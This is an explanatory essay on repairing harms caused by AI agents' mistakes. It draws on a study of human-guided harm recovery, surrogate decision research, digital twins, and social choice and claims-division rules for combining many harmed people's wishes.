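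Sometimes asking people what they want would bother them more than the mistake did. If an agent sends the same newsletter twice to 20,000 people, a one-minute survey of them all would take up about 333 hours of their time, and many would see it as a third unwanted email. The sender can reasonably guess that they want no further contact. The firm can't justify guessing what the designer wants in the same way, because the designer is easy to reach and has lost something important.

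A proxy is a person or model that estimates what someone else would want. The firm's proxy could be a manager, a survey of similar people or the agent itself.

### Training an agent to choose a repair

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, by Christy Li and colleagues, describes a way to build such guesses into an agent. It defines harm recovery as getting a computer from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that people would prefer. A state consists of what the agent can observe, such as the screen, the files and the running programs. The agent's actions and the states they lead to form a trajectory, written τ. A reward function R gives each trajectory a score for how well it repairs the harm. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is then:

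π* = arg max E[R(τ)], provided that the final state is safe

E is the expected score, which is used because the same policy can have different results on different occasions. The condition rules out any repair that leaves the computer in a harmful state, however quick or easy it is. The remaining repairs are compared only by score.

A single score works well if everyone ranks the repairs the same way. If the firm and the designer rank them differently, whoever builds R has to decide whose ranking it follows. The safety condition also covers only what the agent can observe. After the mistaken email, the firm's computer may be in perfect order while 39 other people still have each customer's contact details.

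To find out what the score should reward, Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people each compared two plans in two scenarios and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight qualities from these explanations and turned them into a rubric for scoring plans. Then 230 people judged 1,130 pairs of plans, scoring both plans in each pair from 1 to 5 on every quality and choosing the one they would want the agent to carry out.

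The last column below shows how much one extra point on a quality changed the odds that raters chose a plan, if its other seven scores stayed the same. The percentages follow from the study's regression coefficients.

| Quality | What raters judged | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent can carry out the whole plan | +29% |
| Focus | How well the plan targets the core problem without unnecessary changes | +28% |
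| Comprehensiveness | How thoroughly it deals with every harm | −27% |
| Side harms | How well it avoids new harms | +9%, may be chance |
| Communication | How well it informs users and others affected | +9%, may be chance |
| Autonomy | How far it respects user choice | +6%, may be chance |
| Likelihood of success | How likely it is to work | −2%, may be chance |
| Long-term resolution | How well it prevents a repeat | −8%, may be chance |

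Li and colleagues conclude that people favour fast, targeted repairs over thorough ones. Comprehensiveness has a negative coefficient in their regression, but the regression compares plans with equal scores for focus, success and prevention, so the extra thoroughness may consist largely of extra steps. The result does not mean that people want some of the harm left alone.

Confusing wording may be a simpler explanation for the weak result on side harms. The question was "Are there any side harms caused by Plan A?", but the definition beside it described how well the plan avoided them. Any raters who took a high score to mean more harm would have weakened the result.

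The weights also changed with the scenario's topic. Communication and autonomy counted for more in scenarios about mental-health support, and speed in scenarios about routing city traffic. So a firm should not assume that customers whose details have leaked care mainly about speed.

### Ten plans and 50 tasks

Li and colleagues used the 1,130 judgements to train a reward model, a small language model that scores plans by how likely people are to prefer them. When an agent causes harm, the larger model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes ten candidate plans and the reward model scores each one. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan but may adapt it if something unexpected happens. In another version, GPT-4.1 compares the ten plans in pairs, using the written rubric.

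The researchers tested both versions on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop computer. The tasks include recovering files, stopping malicious programs and dealing with exposed personal data. Each starting situation appears once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. Thirty raters watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one.

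The researchers converted these choices into ratings like those used in chess. The agent with the reward model scored 120 points higher than the same agent without it. On this scale, that lead means odds of 10^(120/400), or about 2 to 1, so raters would prefer its repair in about 67% of comparisons. The version with the written rubric led by 75 points, or 61% of comparisons.

The difference between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance, and an automated judge ranked them in the opposite order. It is therefore uncertain whether training on human choices adds anything to a good written list of criteria.

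A preference rate of 67% also does not mean that the agent repaired 67% of the harms, because the preferred repair can still be a poor one. The study cannot separate the effect of human preferences from the effect of planning, because the unaided agent started without a written plan while the other two picked from ten. The researchers did not test an agent that picked one of the ten plans at random, which would have shown how much planning helps by itself.

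### Whose wishes the raters expressed

All the raters lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language, had a degree and said they had programming skills. In the small first study, Li and colleagues asked raters to imagine being the human affected by the harm. In the larger study, they asked raters which plan they would want "if you were in this situation". Both questions are sensible, but the raters had not suffered the harm themselves.

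Raters could also differ in whom they imagine being. In one example that the researchers gave GPT-4.1, an agent changes a hiring system, which then gives strong applicants low scores. A rater might imagine being a rejected applicant or a manager who has stopped using the system. The applicant may want a new decision and an explanation, while the manager may only want the old system back quickly.

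The rubric's autonomy item favours the user because it concerns user choice and consultation. A plan could score highly by consulting the firm at every step, even if it never consulted the designer.

For BackBench, the researchers told the model that wrote the plans not to email "the user or other stakeholders", because the agent had no credentials for this. They also told their automated judge to count emails sent from the user's account without permission as unnecessary damage. These precautions are reasonable, since a faulty agent can make things worse by writing to people, but they also keep the agent from asking outsiders what they want, which is the most obvious way to find out.

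The final test also gave extra weight to speed, since raters had to prefer the faster of two agents that achieved the same result. One rater judged two agents' messages equally inadequate and chose the agent that took 13 seconds over the one that took 19. The people who received the messages would hardly have cared about a six-second difference.

In one BackBench task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To repair this, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, and posts the file in the right channel. It also explains the error to "the appropriate stakeholders", but Li and colleagues do not specify whether these include the employees.

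The accounting team may be satisfied with this repair, but an employee whose salary was visible may want to know who opened the file, how long it was there and whether anyone downloaded it. The agent may destroy that information if it deletes the message without first saving the channel's records. The raters' preference for a fast and narrow repair is weak evidence of what this employee would choose.

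### Different values, different roles or noise

Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and they often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters chose each plan about half the time, they would agree by chance on about 65 pairs, and a kappa of 0.15 corresponds to agreement on about 75. With so few pairs, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.3.

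Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to real differences in what people value. This is plausible, especially because they asked GPT-4.1 for scenarios without a single clear best solution. But tired or confused raters would also disagree, and raters had to give 16 scores for each pair before making the final choice. Raters with identical values could also disagree if one imagined being the applicant and the other the manager.

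A follow-up study could distinguish these explanations by showing the same raters the same pairs two weeks later. If everyone preferred the same plan and all the disagreement came from carelessness, raters would match their own earlier choices only about 58% of the time, no more often than they matched a stranger's. If the disagreement came from stable differences in values, raters might repeat 90% of their own choices and still disagree with each other.

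The researchers could also randomly assign raters to answer as either the user or the employee whose data leaked. Higher agreement within each role would show that much of the original disagreement came from raters imagining themselves in different positions. People who have suffered a similar harm should form another group, because imagining a leak may differ from experiencing one.

If ratings disagree because of noise, collecting more will produce a better score. If they disagree because raters hold different values, more ratings will only make the average more precise, and a repair based on that average may suit few people. If they disagree because raters have different roles, agents need a separate score based on the wishes of harmed parties.

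### Relatives who decide for patients

Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In the United States, the law usually requires surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

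Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates. A firm usually knows much less about a customer than a wife knows about her husband, so it should not be very confident in its guesses about what the customer wants.

A high success rate can also be misleading if nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which surrogates predicted patients' choices about hypothetical strokes and were right 76.5% of the time overall. For the choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18 because almost everybody wanted the drug. For the choice between the drug and taking part in a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was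 −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

A firm that predicts that its customers want the correct delivery date will nearly always be right, but this is no evidence that it can tell which customers want a phone call.

The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues report that such discussions did not improve predictions, and *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which the discussions mainly made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, reports a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients. It includes one study in which earlier discussions were associated with better predictions, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to patients talk about their values.

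Estimates of another person's wishes go wrong partly because people cannot entirely put their own wishes aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that wrong predictions could also reflect differences in how much risk the two partners would accept. A manager who would happily take 50 euros and forget a leak may similarly underestimate how much the leak worries a customer.

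Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the general public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These cases were probably easier than average, but the rule used no personal information about the patient.

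The researchers suggest that such predictions could inform surrogates, replace them, or be an option that people choose in advance. The last use is attractive for agents because it lets people decide who guesses for them. A gym could ask new members whether they would usually prefer the next available place or a refund if a booking is wrongly cancelled.

Families may resist predictions that take the decision away from them. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using algorithms to predict patients' wishes, but surrogates wanted to determine how treatment decisions were made. They also feared that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. The first fear applies even more strongly to a firm that would save money if its software predicted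 that customers wanted nothing.

### Victims and onlookers

Onlookers may also want a different kind of repair from the victim. FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*, studied this with a game about dividing ten dollars. One player proposes a division, such as nine dollars for the proposer and one for the other player. According to PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), the second player could respond in several ways, including these:

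| Response to a split of 9 and 1 | The proposer gets | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

People who received unfair offers most often chose to compensate themselves without taking money from the proposer. Onlookers deciding for someone else chose to reverse the split significantly more often than recipients did. The victim gets nine dollars either way, so onlookers were willing to compensate the victim but also wanted the proposer to lose money.

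The difference may depend on who pays. Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2018), in *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, gave onlookers in hypothetical games 50 dollars or euros. Each dollar or euro they spent could add three to the victim's money or take three from the unfair player's. In the first experiment, 31% of those who watched a single game chose compensation, 7% chose punishment and 61% kept their money. Onlookers generally preferred compensation in all the experiments that offered both options, even when punishment did more to make the players equal.

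Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, found a similar pattern among victims and onlookers when they varied how much compensation was available. In their other experiments, people considered onlookers more moral if they punished a wrongdoer, but did not think the same of victims, which suggests why onlookers might still punish. Someone who chooses a repair in public may therefore pick a harsh one partly to look principled.

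The studies involved small sums and deliberate unfairness, so their results apply only loosely to a software mistake. They still give a reason not to ask onlookers what the firm deserves. If an agent leaks a customer's details, an outside adviser may want the firm to fire someone, while the customer may mostly want a new phone number.

### What people want after online harassment

Surveys about harassment on social media cover harms closer to those that agents cause, since an agent can also publish an attack or expose someone's private information. In *Drawing from Justice Theories to Support Targets of Online Harassment*, Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020) asked 573 US adults to rate ten ways a site might respond to harassment. People generally favoured banning the offender, removing the content and requiring an apology. They disliked the idea of the site making the target less visible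 to other users.

Some differences between groups would be hard to guess. American Indian and Alaska Native participants were less in favour of bans than white participants. Transgender participants were less in favour of payment, even though transgender people in the United States face substantial economic disadvantages. People who had been harassed were more likely to want greater exposure on the site, perhaps because it would let them answer false claims.

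People who had harassed others were more likely to oppose bans and the removal of content. This is a reason not to let the party responsible for a harm estimate the victim's wishes. The firm did not harass anyone, but it too may judge repairs to be less desirable when it would rather avoid them.

In a larger survey, *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023) asked 3,993 people in 13 countries and several Caribbean states to imagine four kinds of harassment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 4.18 for removing the content, 4.07 for banning the offender, 3.72 for a public apology and 3.16 for payment. People in most of the other countries favoured payment and apologies more than people in the United States did, and favoured removal and bans less.

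The survey suggests that a firm would improve its guess only a little by using facts about each person, such as country, gender and number of children. Country was the best predictor, but none of these characteristics explained more than about 15% of the variation in how people rated a remedy. Payment had the lowest average rating, but its ratings also varied the most, so a firm that never offered money would disappoint many people.

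*Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) reports the preferences of 116 people who said they had been exposed to online abuse. Of these, 78 wanted platforms to suspend abusers, 51 wanted them to remove abusive content and 45 wanted them to label it. In interviews, most people who had suffered severe abuse preferred removal, while most who had suffered moderate abuse preferred labels, and some of them worried that removal would look like censorship. A guess about whether a victim wants content removed would therefore often be wrong, even if it were based on what other victims wanted.

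### Language models as stand-ins

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about a person to predict their answers. If twins worked well, the firm could ask a twin of each silent customer what they would want. Early results looked promising. In a study based on two-hour interviews, twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated them, and another study reported 88%.

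In a harder test, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They calculated accuracy by dividing the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

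| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all the personal answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Model with only 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full twins, which were given hundreds of personal answers, were only 0.002 more accurate than those given basic demographic facts, a statistically insignificant difference. The personal answers improved the correlation more, but it was still weak at 0.20. This correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

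This difference partly explains the earlier optimism. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated its correlation across many questions for each person, so a model can score well by knowing what most people prefer, such as refunds over insults. But to choose a repair for one silent customer, the firm needs to know how that customer differs from the others.

Twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, and the researchers estimated that the average answer of ten people would be about as accurate. To learn what customers generally prefer after a leak, the firm could telephone ten people in a similar position instead of building 14 twins.

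*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) points to the same problem. It tested whether models could predict individuals' answers to personality questionnaires from text they had written. Many models had low average errors, but their predictions stayed close to what people typically answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Newer models may do better, but before relying on one, a firm should ask for evidence that it correctly predicts the wishes of people who want unusual things.

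*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) includes a more practical test, which compares people's ratings of the messages that models selected with their ratings of randomly selected messages and of the best available ones. Researchers could test repairs in the same way by asking harmed people to rate the repair a model would have picked for them, the repair a common default would give them, and one picked at random. If the model did no better than the default, the firm would have no reason to collect personal data for its predictions.

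### Acting on a guess

The firm should start with the repairs that nearly everyone wants, such as giving people the correct date and stopping the agent from sending unchecked emails, because a guess about these will rarely be wrong. When wishes differ, the firm should choose the repair that leaves the most other repairs available, even if it is not the most popular one.

Suppose 90% of the silent customers would like the firm to erase its sealed copy of the email, and each would value this at 10 euros. The other 10% will later need the copy to prove that the firm disclosed their details, and each would lose 300 euros without it. Averaged over all the customers, erasing the copy brings a benefit of 9 euros and a loss of 30 euros. The firm should therefore keep it, even though a guess that a customer wants it erased would be right nine times out of ten. Keeping the copy also lets the firm change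 its decision later, since erasure is irreversible.

Waiting can also remove options, so the user should hide a false accusation at once and save a copy, so that the accused person can still ask for a labelled version of the post. A public correction should also come soon, since the original readers may stop visiting the page.

The firm should also disclose its guess, preferably before acting on it. It could have written in its original notice: "If you don't reply, we will keep one sealed copy of the email and won't contact you again. You can change this at any time." Customers would then know what would happen if they didn't reply, and the firm would not have to disturb them with a second message. If the firm used a model to make the guess, it should say so and explain what information the model used.

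Customers should be able to revise the guess about their wishes without showing that it was unreasonable. They would still need evidence to claim 3,000 euros, but not to ask for an explanation after all. Since the firm cannot keep every case open forever, it could set a deadline of, say, two years from when a customer learns of the leak, and put some money aside for late claims. The usual limits on disproportionate repairs would still apply.

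A guess about a person's wishes should never reduce what they would receive under the ordinary standard. A firm may use a prediction to decide whether to offer a phone call or a letter first, but it should not offer 100 euros to a customer whose documented loss is 1,000 just because similar customers usually accept 100. Otherwise the firm would gain whenever it predicted that people expect little.

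| Situation | What to do before anyone replies | What the harmed person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen silent customers | Send the correct date, keep a sealed copy and send no further messages | Claim for a loss, ask for an explanation or have their details erased |
| A stranger loses a place on a gym's waiting list | Restore or hold the place until shortly before the class | Take a refund or a later class instead |
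| An agent publishes a false accusation | Hide the post and save a copy | Ask for a correction, a labelled version or permanent removal |
| An agent sends 20,000 duplicate newsletters | Stop the agent and send nothing more | Complain or unsubscribe |

For the spreadsheet in the public chat channel, the agent should hide the message immediately and save the record of who opened it. The company should then tell the employees what was visible and for how long. After that, it does not have to guess what they want, because it can ask them that afternoon. One may want the colleagues who downloaded the file to delete it, and another may prefer that nobody mention the salaries again.

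## Combining the wishes of many harmed people

The employees whose salaries appeared in the public channel can each choose their own repair only if it doesn't interfere with the others' repairs. The company can get a downloaded copy deleted for one employee without affecting anyone else. But it cannot both write to all staff about the leak, as a second employee may want, and never mention it again, as a third would prefer. Shared decisions like this require a way to combine people's wishes, as does dividing money when there is too little to cover every loss.

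### Who counts, and for how much

Suppose the firm with the delivery plan is nearly insolvent and has only 2,000 euros to compensate its 40 customers. Three of them lost 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros by relying on the wrong date. The other 37 lost no money, although strangers now have their contact details. If each customer has one vote and supports whatever pays them most, they will vote 37 to 3 to share the money equally. Everyone then gets 50 euros, and the three who lost a total of 6,000 euros recover 150 between them.

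Weighting votes by loss has the opposite fault. With one vote per euro lost, the three customers who lost money have all 6,000 votes and the other 37 have none, even on what the firm should do about the leak, which affects all 40. The customer who lost 3,000 euros has half the votes and can block anything that needs a majority.

Another possibility is to give anyone facing grave harm a veto. A customer hiding from a stalker could use it to stop the firm from publishing an account that names its customers. The veto should cover only the decision that creates the danger. If it covered the entire repair, the same customer could hold up everyone's payments until the firm offered something extra.

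Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss anonymity, a common democratic requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Weighted votes and personal vetoes both violate anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who train AI systems might sometimes have good reason to violate it, for example if some evaluators have more experience. A large loss is a different kind of reason to give someone's vote more weight, since it gives them more at stake but not better judgement.

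Conitzer and colleagues also ask who belongs to the group whose preferences should count. Small children may need someone to speak for them. If the group is too large to ask everyone, organisers can select a representative sample, as they do for citizens' assemblies. Online votes need protection against people who vote under several names, such as a customer with five email addresses.

The firm can avoid much of the difficulty by asking customers only about the decisions that affect them. All 40 should have an equal vote on shared decisions about the leak, but only the three who lost money should be asked how to divide the compensation.

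### Majorities that go round in a circle

Now suppose an insurer has paid the three losses, and the firm can spend its 2,000 euros on one further repair for all 40 customers. It could pay an expert to investigate the leak and send everyone a full explanation (A), give each customer 50 euros (B), or make the agent safer without writing to anyone again, a quiet fix (C). The customers rank these as follows:

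| Number of customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A, explanation | B, money | C, quiet fix |
| 13 | B, money | C, quiet fix | A, explanation |
| 12 | C, quiet fix | A, explanation | B, money |

Customers prefer the explanation to the money by 27 to 13, the money to the quiet fix by 28 to 12, and the quiet fix to the explanation by 25 to 15. The majority preferences form a voting cycle, even though each customer has a consistent ranking. Whichever repair the firm chooses, most customers would rather have a different one.

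A cycle gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the firm wants the quiet fix, it can first ask customers to choose between the explanation and the money. The explanation wins, then loses to the quiet fix in a second vote. The firm could get either of the other results by starting with a different pair.

Voting methods that use the full rankings don't depend on the order of votes. Under the Borda count, each customer gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. The explanation gets 42 points, the money 41 and the quiet fix 37. The explanation also wins if the firm counts only first choices, or if it eliminates the quiet fix for having the fewest first choices and transfers those 12 votes to those customers' second choices.

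Voting methods do not always agree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each produce a different winner.

The firm could also influence the result by adding options. Suppose it offers a second quiet fix from a slightly worse contractor, and every customer ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first choice gets three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. The original quiet fix moves from last place to first with 77 points, ahead of the money with 69 and the explanation with 57, although no customer has changed how they rank the original three repairs.

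If the firm counts only first choices, adding near-copies of an option hurts it instead. Listing email and letter explanations separately might split the explanation's 15 votes into eight and seven, and the money would win with 13. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant with 52% support loses to an Indian one if the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options.

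Customers can manipulate the vote too. When the firm counts first choices, the 13 who favour money get the explanation, which they like least. If they all pretend to favour the quiet fix, it wins 25 to 15 and they get their second choice. Conitzer and colleagues, citing theorems by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, say that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

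### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It considers four requirements:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people may have.
2. The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
3. If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
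4. The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. Under a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B, whatever anyone else wants.

Majority voting breaks the second requirement when there is a cycle. The Borda count breaks the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It ranked the explanation above the quiet fix by 42 points to 37, but if the firm withdraws the offer of money, the quiet fix beats the explanation by 25 to 15, even though no customer has changed their preference between the two.

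The theorem still leaves the firm with several good options. It does not apply to a choice between two repairs, where a majority vote cannot produce a cycle. Some sets of rankings also rule out cycles. For instance, majority voting would give a consistent ranking if the customers differed only in how much contact they wanted from the firm, and each preferred repairs closer to their own ideal. With three repairs, nobody would then rank the middle one last. In the example, however, each repair is ranked last by at least 12 customers.

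Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so a customer who slightly prefers money to an explanation counts the same as one who badly needs the money. The theorem concerns a single collective ranking, which the firm does not need if each customer can have a different repair.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a fair method for combining rankings must usually give up the fourth requirement. The firm therefore has to use an imperfect method. It should announce the method and the options before it sees the replies, so that it cannot choose a method and options that give the result it wants.

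### Valuations, bargaining and menus

The firm could take account of how strongly people feel by asking what each repair is worth to them in euros. Suppose it is considering a public account of its mistakes that mentions the three failed deliveries. The 37 other customers each value publication at 20 euros, or 740 in total. The three fear that their own clients will recognise them, and each would pay 300 euros to prevent it, or 900 in total. The result depends on the method:

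| Method | Result | How someone might gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The firm publishes, by 37 votes to 3 | Nobody can gain when there are only two options |
| Summed valuations | The firm does not publish, by 900 euros to 740 | By overstating a valuation |
| Bargaining | The firm might publish an account without the three deliveries | By pretending not to need an agreement |
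| Individual choice | Each of the three decides whether the account mentions their delivery | Nobody can gain if the choice affects only the chooser |

Adding up everyone's valuations protects the three customers here, but one of the other 37 could change the result by claiming that publication is worth 200 euros to them instead of 20, which would raise the total in favour to 920 euros.

The Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, removes this incentive. Anyone whose valuation changes the result pays the net loss that change causes everyone else. The others together value publication at 720 euros and its prevention at 900, so the exaggerating customer would have to pay 180 euros for something worth 20, and does better by being honest. The tax is poorly suited to repair, because it would charge harmed people for influencing how the firm treats them. It would also leave poorer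 customers with less influence, since they can afford to offer less.

Taking the median is a simpler protection against exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4 but the median stays at 6. People who only want the result to be as close as possible to their true rating cannot gain by lying when the median is used.

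But the median also ignores large losses. If 37 customers think the right payment is 20 euros, and the other three say 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the median is still 20.

Bargaining can produce repairs that nobody had put to a vote, such as an account that leaves out the three deliveries. Its weakness is that it favors people who have good alternatives to a deal. Suppose two customers must agree on how to share 1,000 euros and get nothing if they fail. The mathematician John Nash's solution gives them 500 each, provided an extra euro is worth the same to both. If one could get 400 euros by suing alone, the solution gives each customer what they could get without a deal, plus half of the remaining 600. The one who can sue gets 700 and the other gets 300, even if the other lost more.

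A menu lets each customer choose a repair without persuading the others. If every item costs the same, customers have no reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues similarly note that a group that disagrees about restaurants can split up so that a minority does not have to eat somewhere it dislikes. But a menu cannot settle whether the firm publishes an account, because an account is either public or not.

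### Dividing 2,000 euros among losses of 6,000

If the insurer refuses to pay, the three customers have valid claims for 6,000 euros against a firm that has 2,000. Economists call this a claims problem. Barry O'Neill analysed such problems mathematically in 1982, as did Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in 1985. There are several reasonable ways to divide the money.

Under proportional division, all customers recover the same share of their losses. The firm has a third of what it owes, so each customer recovers a third of their loss. This treats every euro of loss alike, and nobody can gain by splitting one claim into several.

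The equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, but never more than their claim. Each customer gets 667 euros, which is less than the smallest loss. This rule favours small claims, which may make sense if everybody has similar urgent expenses.

The equal-losses rule leaves everyone with the same unpaid amount where possible. Splitting the 4,000 euro shortfall equally would leave each customer 1,333 short, but the first customer lost only 1,000 and so receives nothing. The other two share the remaining shortfall of 3,000 euros, or 1,500 each, and receive 500 and 1,500. This rule gives priority to the largest losses, on the view that people can absorb a small loss more easily.

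The fourth division comes from a passage in the Talmud, a central text of Jewish law, on how to divide a dead man's estate among creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* cites the division of an estate of 300 in proportion to the debts, into 50, 100 and 150. An estate of 200 is divided into 50, 75 and 75, which is not proportional. Aumann (2002) writes in *Game Theory in the Talmud* that the pattern had eluded commentators for two millennia.

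Aumann and Maschler explained it with another Talmudic rule, about two people who hold a garment. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the second concedes the half they don't claim. They split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second one quarter.

The calculation starts from half of each of the three customers' claims: 500, 1,000 and 1,500 euros. These add up to 3,000, more than the firm has, so it pays the customers equally but stops paying each one who reaches half their claim. The first customer gets 500, and the other two split the remaining 1,500 and get 750 each.

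The garment rule gives the same result for any two customers. The first two together receive 1,250 euros. The first claims only 1,000, so he concedes 250 to the second. They split the disputed 1,000 equally, so the first gets 500 and the second gets 750. The second and third customers together receive 1,500. Each claims more than that, so they split it equally.

| Rule | Lost 1,000 euros | Lost 2,000 euros | Lost 3,000 euros |
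|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Equal awards | 667 | 667 | 667 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Talmud | 500 | 750 | 750 |

The Talmud rule treats gains and losses symmetrically. If the firm had 4,000 euros, leaving it 2,000 short, the customers would bear losses of 500, 750 and 750. The rule gives roughly equal awards when money is very scarce and roughly equal losses when there is nearly enough to repay everyone.

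The rules also differ in how much a customer can gain by exaggerating a claim. If the third customer claims 4,000 euros instead of 3,000, equal losses would give that customer the entire 2,000. Proportional division would raise the customer's award from 1,000 to 1,143 euros, while the award would stay the same under equal awards and the Talmud rule. The firm should therefore avoid equal losses unless it can check the claims carefully.

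If the three customers voted, the Talmud division would beat each of the other rules by two votes to one, but mainly because the middle customer gets the most from it, so the vote would not establish which rule is fairest. As with rules for cancelling mistaken trades, people can judge more fairly before they know which side they will be on. A firm whose agent deals with many customers could state in its terms how it will divide the money if it cannot pay everyone.

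### When one client can block a settlement

Legal institutions also have to decide when a majority may bind people who disagree. Rule 1.8(g) of the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, quoted in New York Legal Ethics' *ABA Opinion 06-438* (2006), forbids a lawyer who represents several clients from settling their claims as a group unless each client gives informed consent in writing. The lawyer must tell the clients about all the claims and how each person shares in the settlement.

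Suppose one lawyer represents the three customers, and the firm offers 2,000 euros to settle all their claims. If the lawyer proposes to divide the money by equal losses, the lawyer must tell the customer who would get nothing. That customer can refuse to sign, and the other two cannot overrule the refusal.

Delegating the decision does not solve the problem. New York Legal Ethics' *Disaggregating the Aggregate Settlement Rule* cites a 1999 case in which a group settlement was invalid because a small group of plaintiffs had made the decision. The D.C. Bar advises that a lawyer ordinarily cannot rely on a client's advance promise not to object to a settlement. However, New York's version of the rule allows an exception if a court approves the settlement, according to New York City Bar's *Aggregate Settlements* (2009).

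Requiring unanimous consent protects people with unusual losses, but it also lets any client hold out for more, like the landowners in Calabresi and Melamed's example. Morgan (2012) examines proposed principles that would let a non-unanimous vote settle many claims. Morgan acknowledges the practical concerns behind the proposal but concludes that it does too little to protect the values behind the existing rule.

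### Harrington v. Purdue Pharma

Bankruptcy law gives majorities more power. Once a US court confirms a company's reorganisation plan, the plan binds even creditors who voted against it. *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2024, concerned a limit on this power.

Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 as lawsuits over the opioid crisis mounted. Under its plan, the Sackler family, which owned the company, would contribute billions of dollars. In return, opioid victims would lose the right to sue the family, even those who had not agreed. Over 95% of voting creditors supported the plan, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Non-Consensual Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11 Plans*, but thousands of victims objected.

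The Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) explains the majority's view that bankruptcy rests on a "simple bargain" in which debtors are freed from their debts because they make virtually all their assets available to creditors. The Sacklers wanted much the same protection without filing for bankruptcy themselves. The majority held that the bankruptcy statute does not generally allow this without the claimants' consent. It did not object to releases that claimants accept, and it noted that Congress could change the law, as it had for asbestos cases.

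Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the four dissenting justices, argued that victims needed a collective solution. If everyone sued separately, the first few to win might use up all the money. Kavanaugh saw no good reason to believe that any victim would recover anything without the releases.

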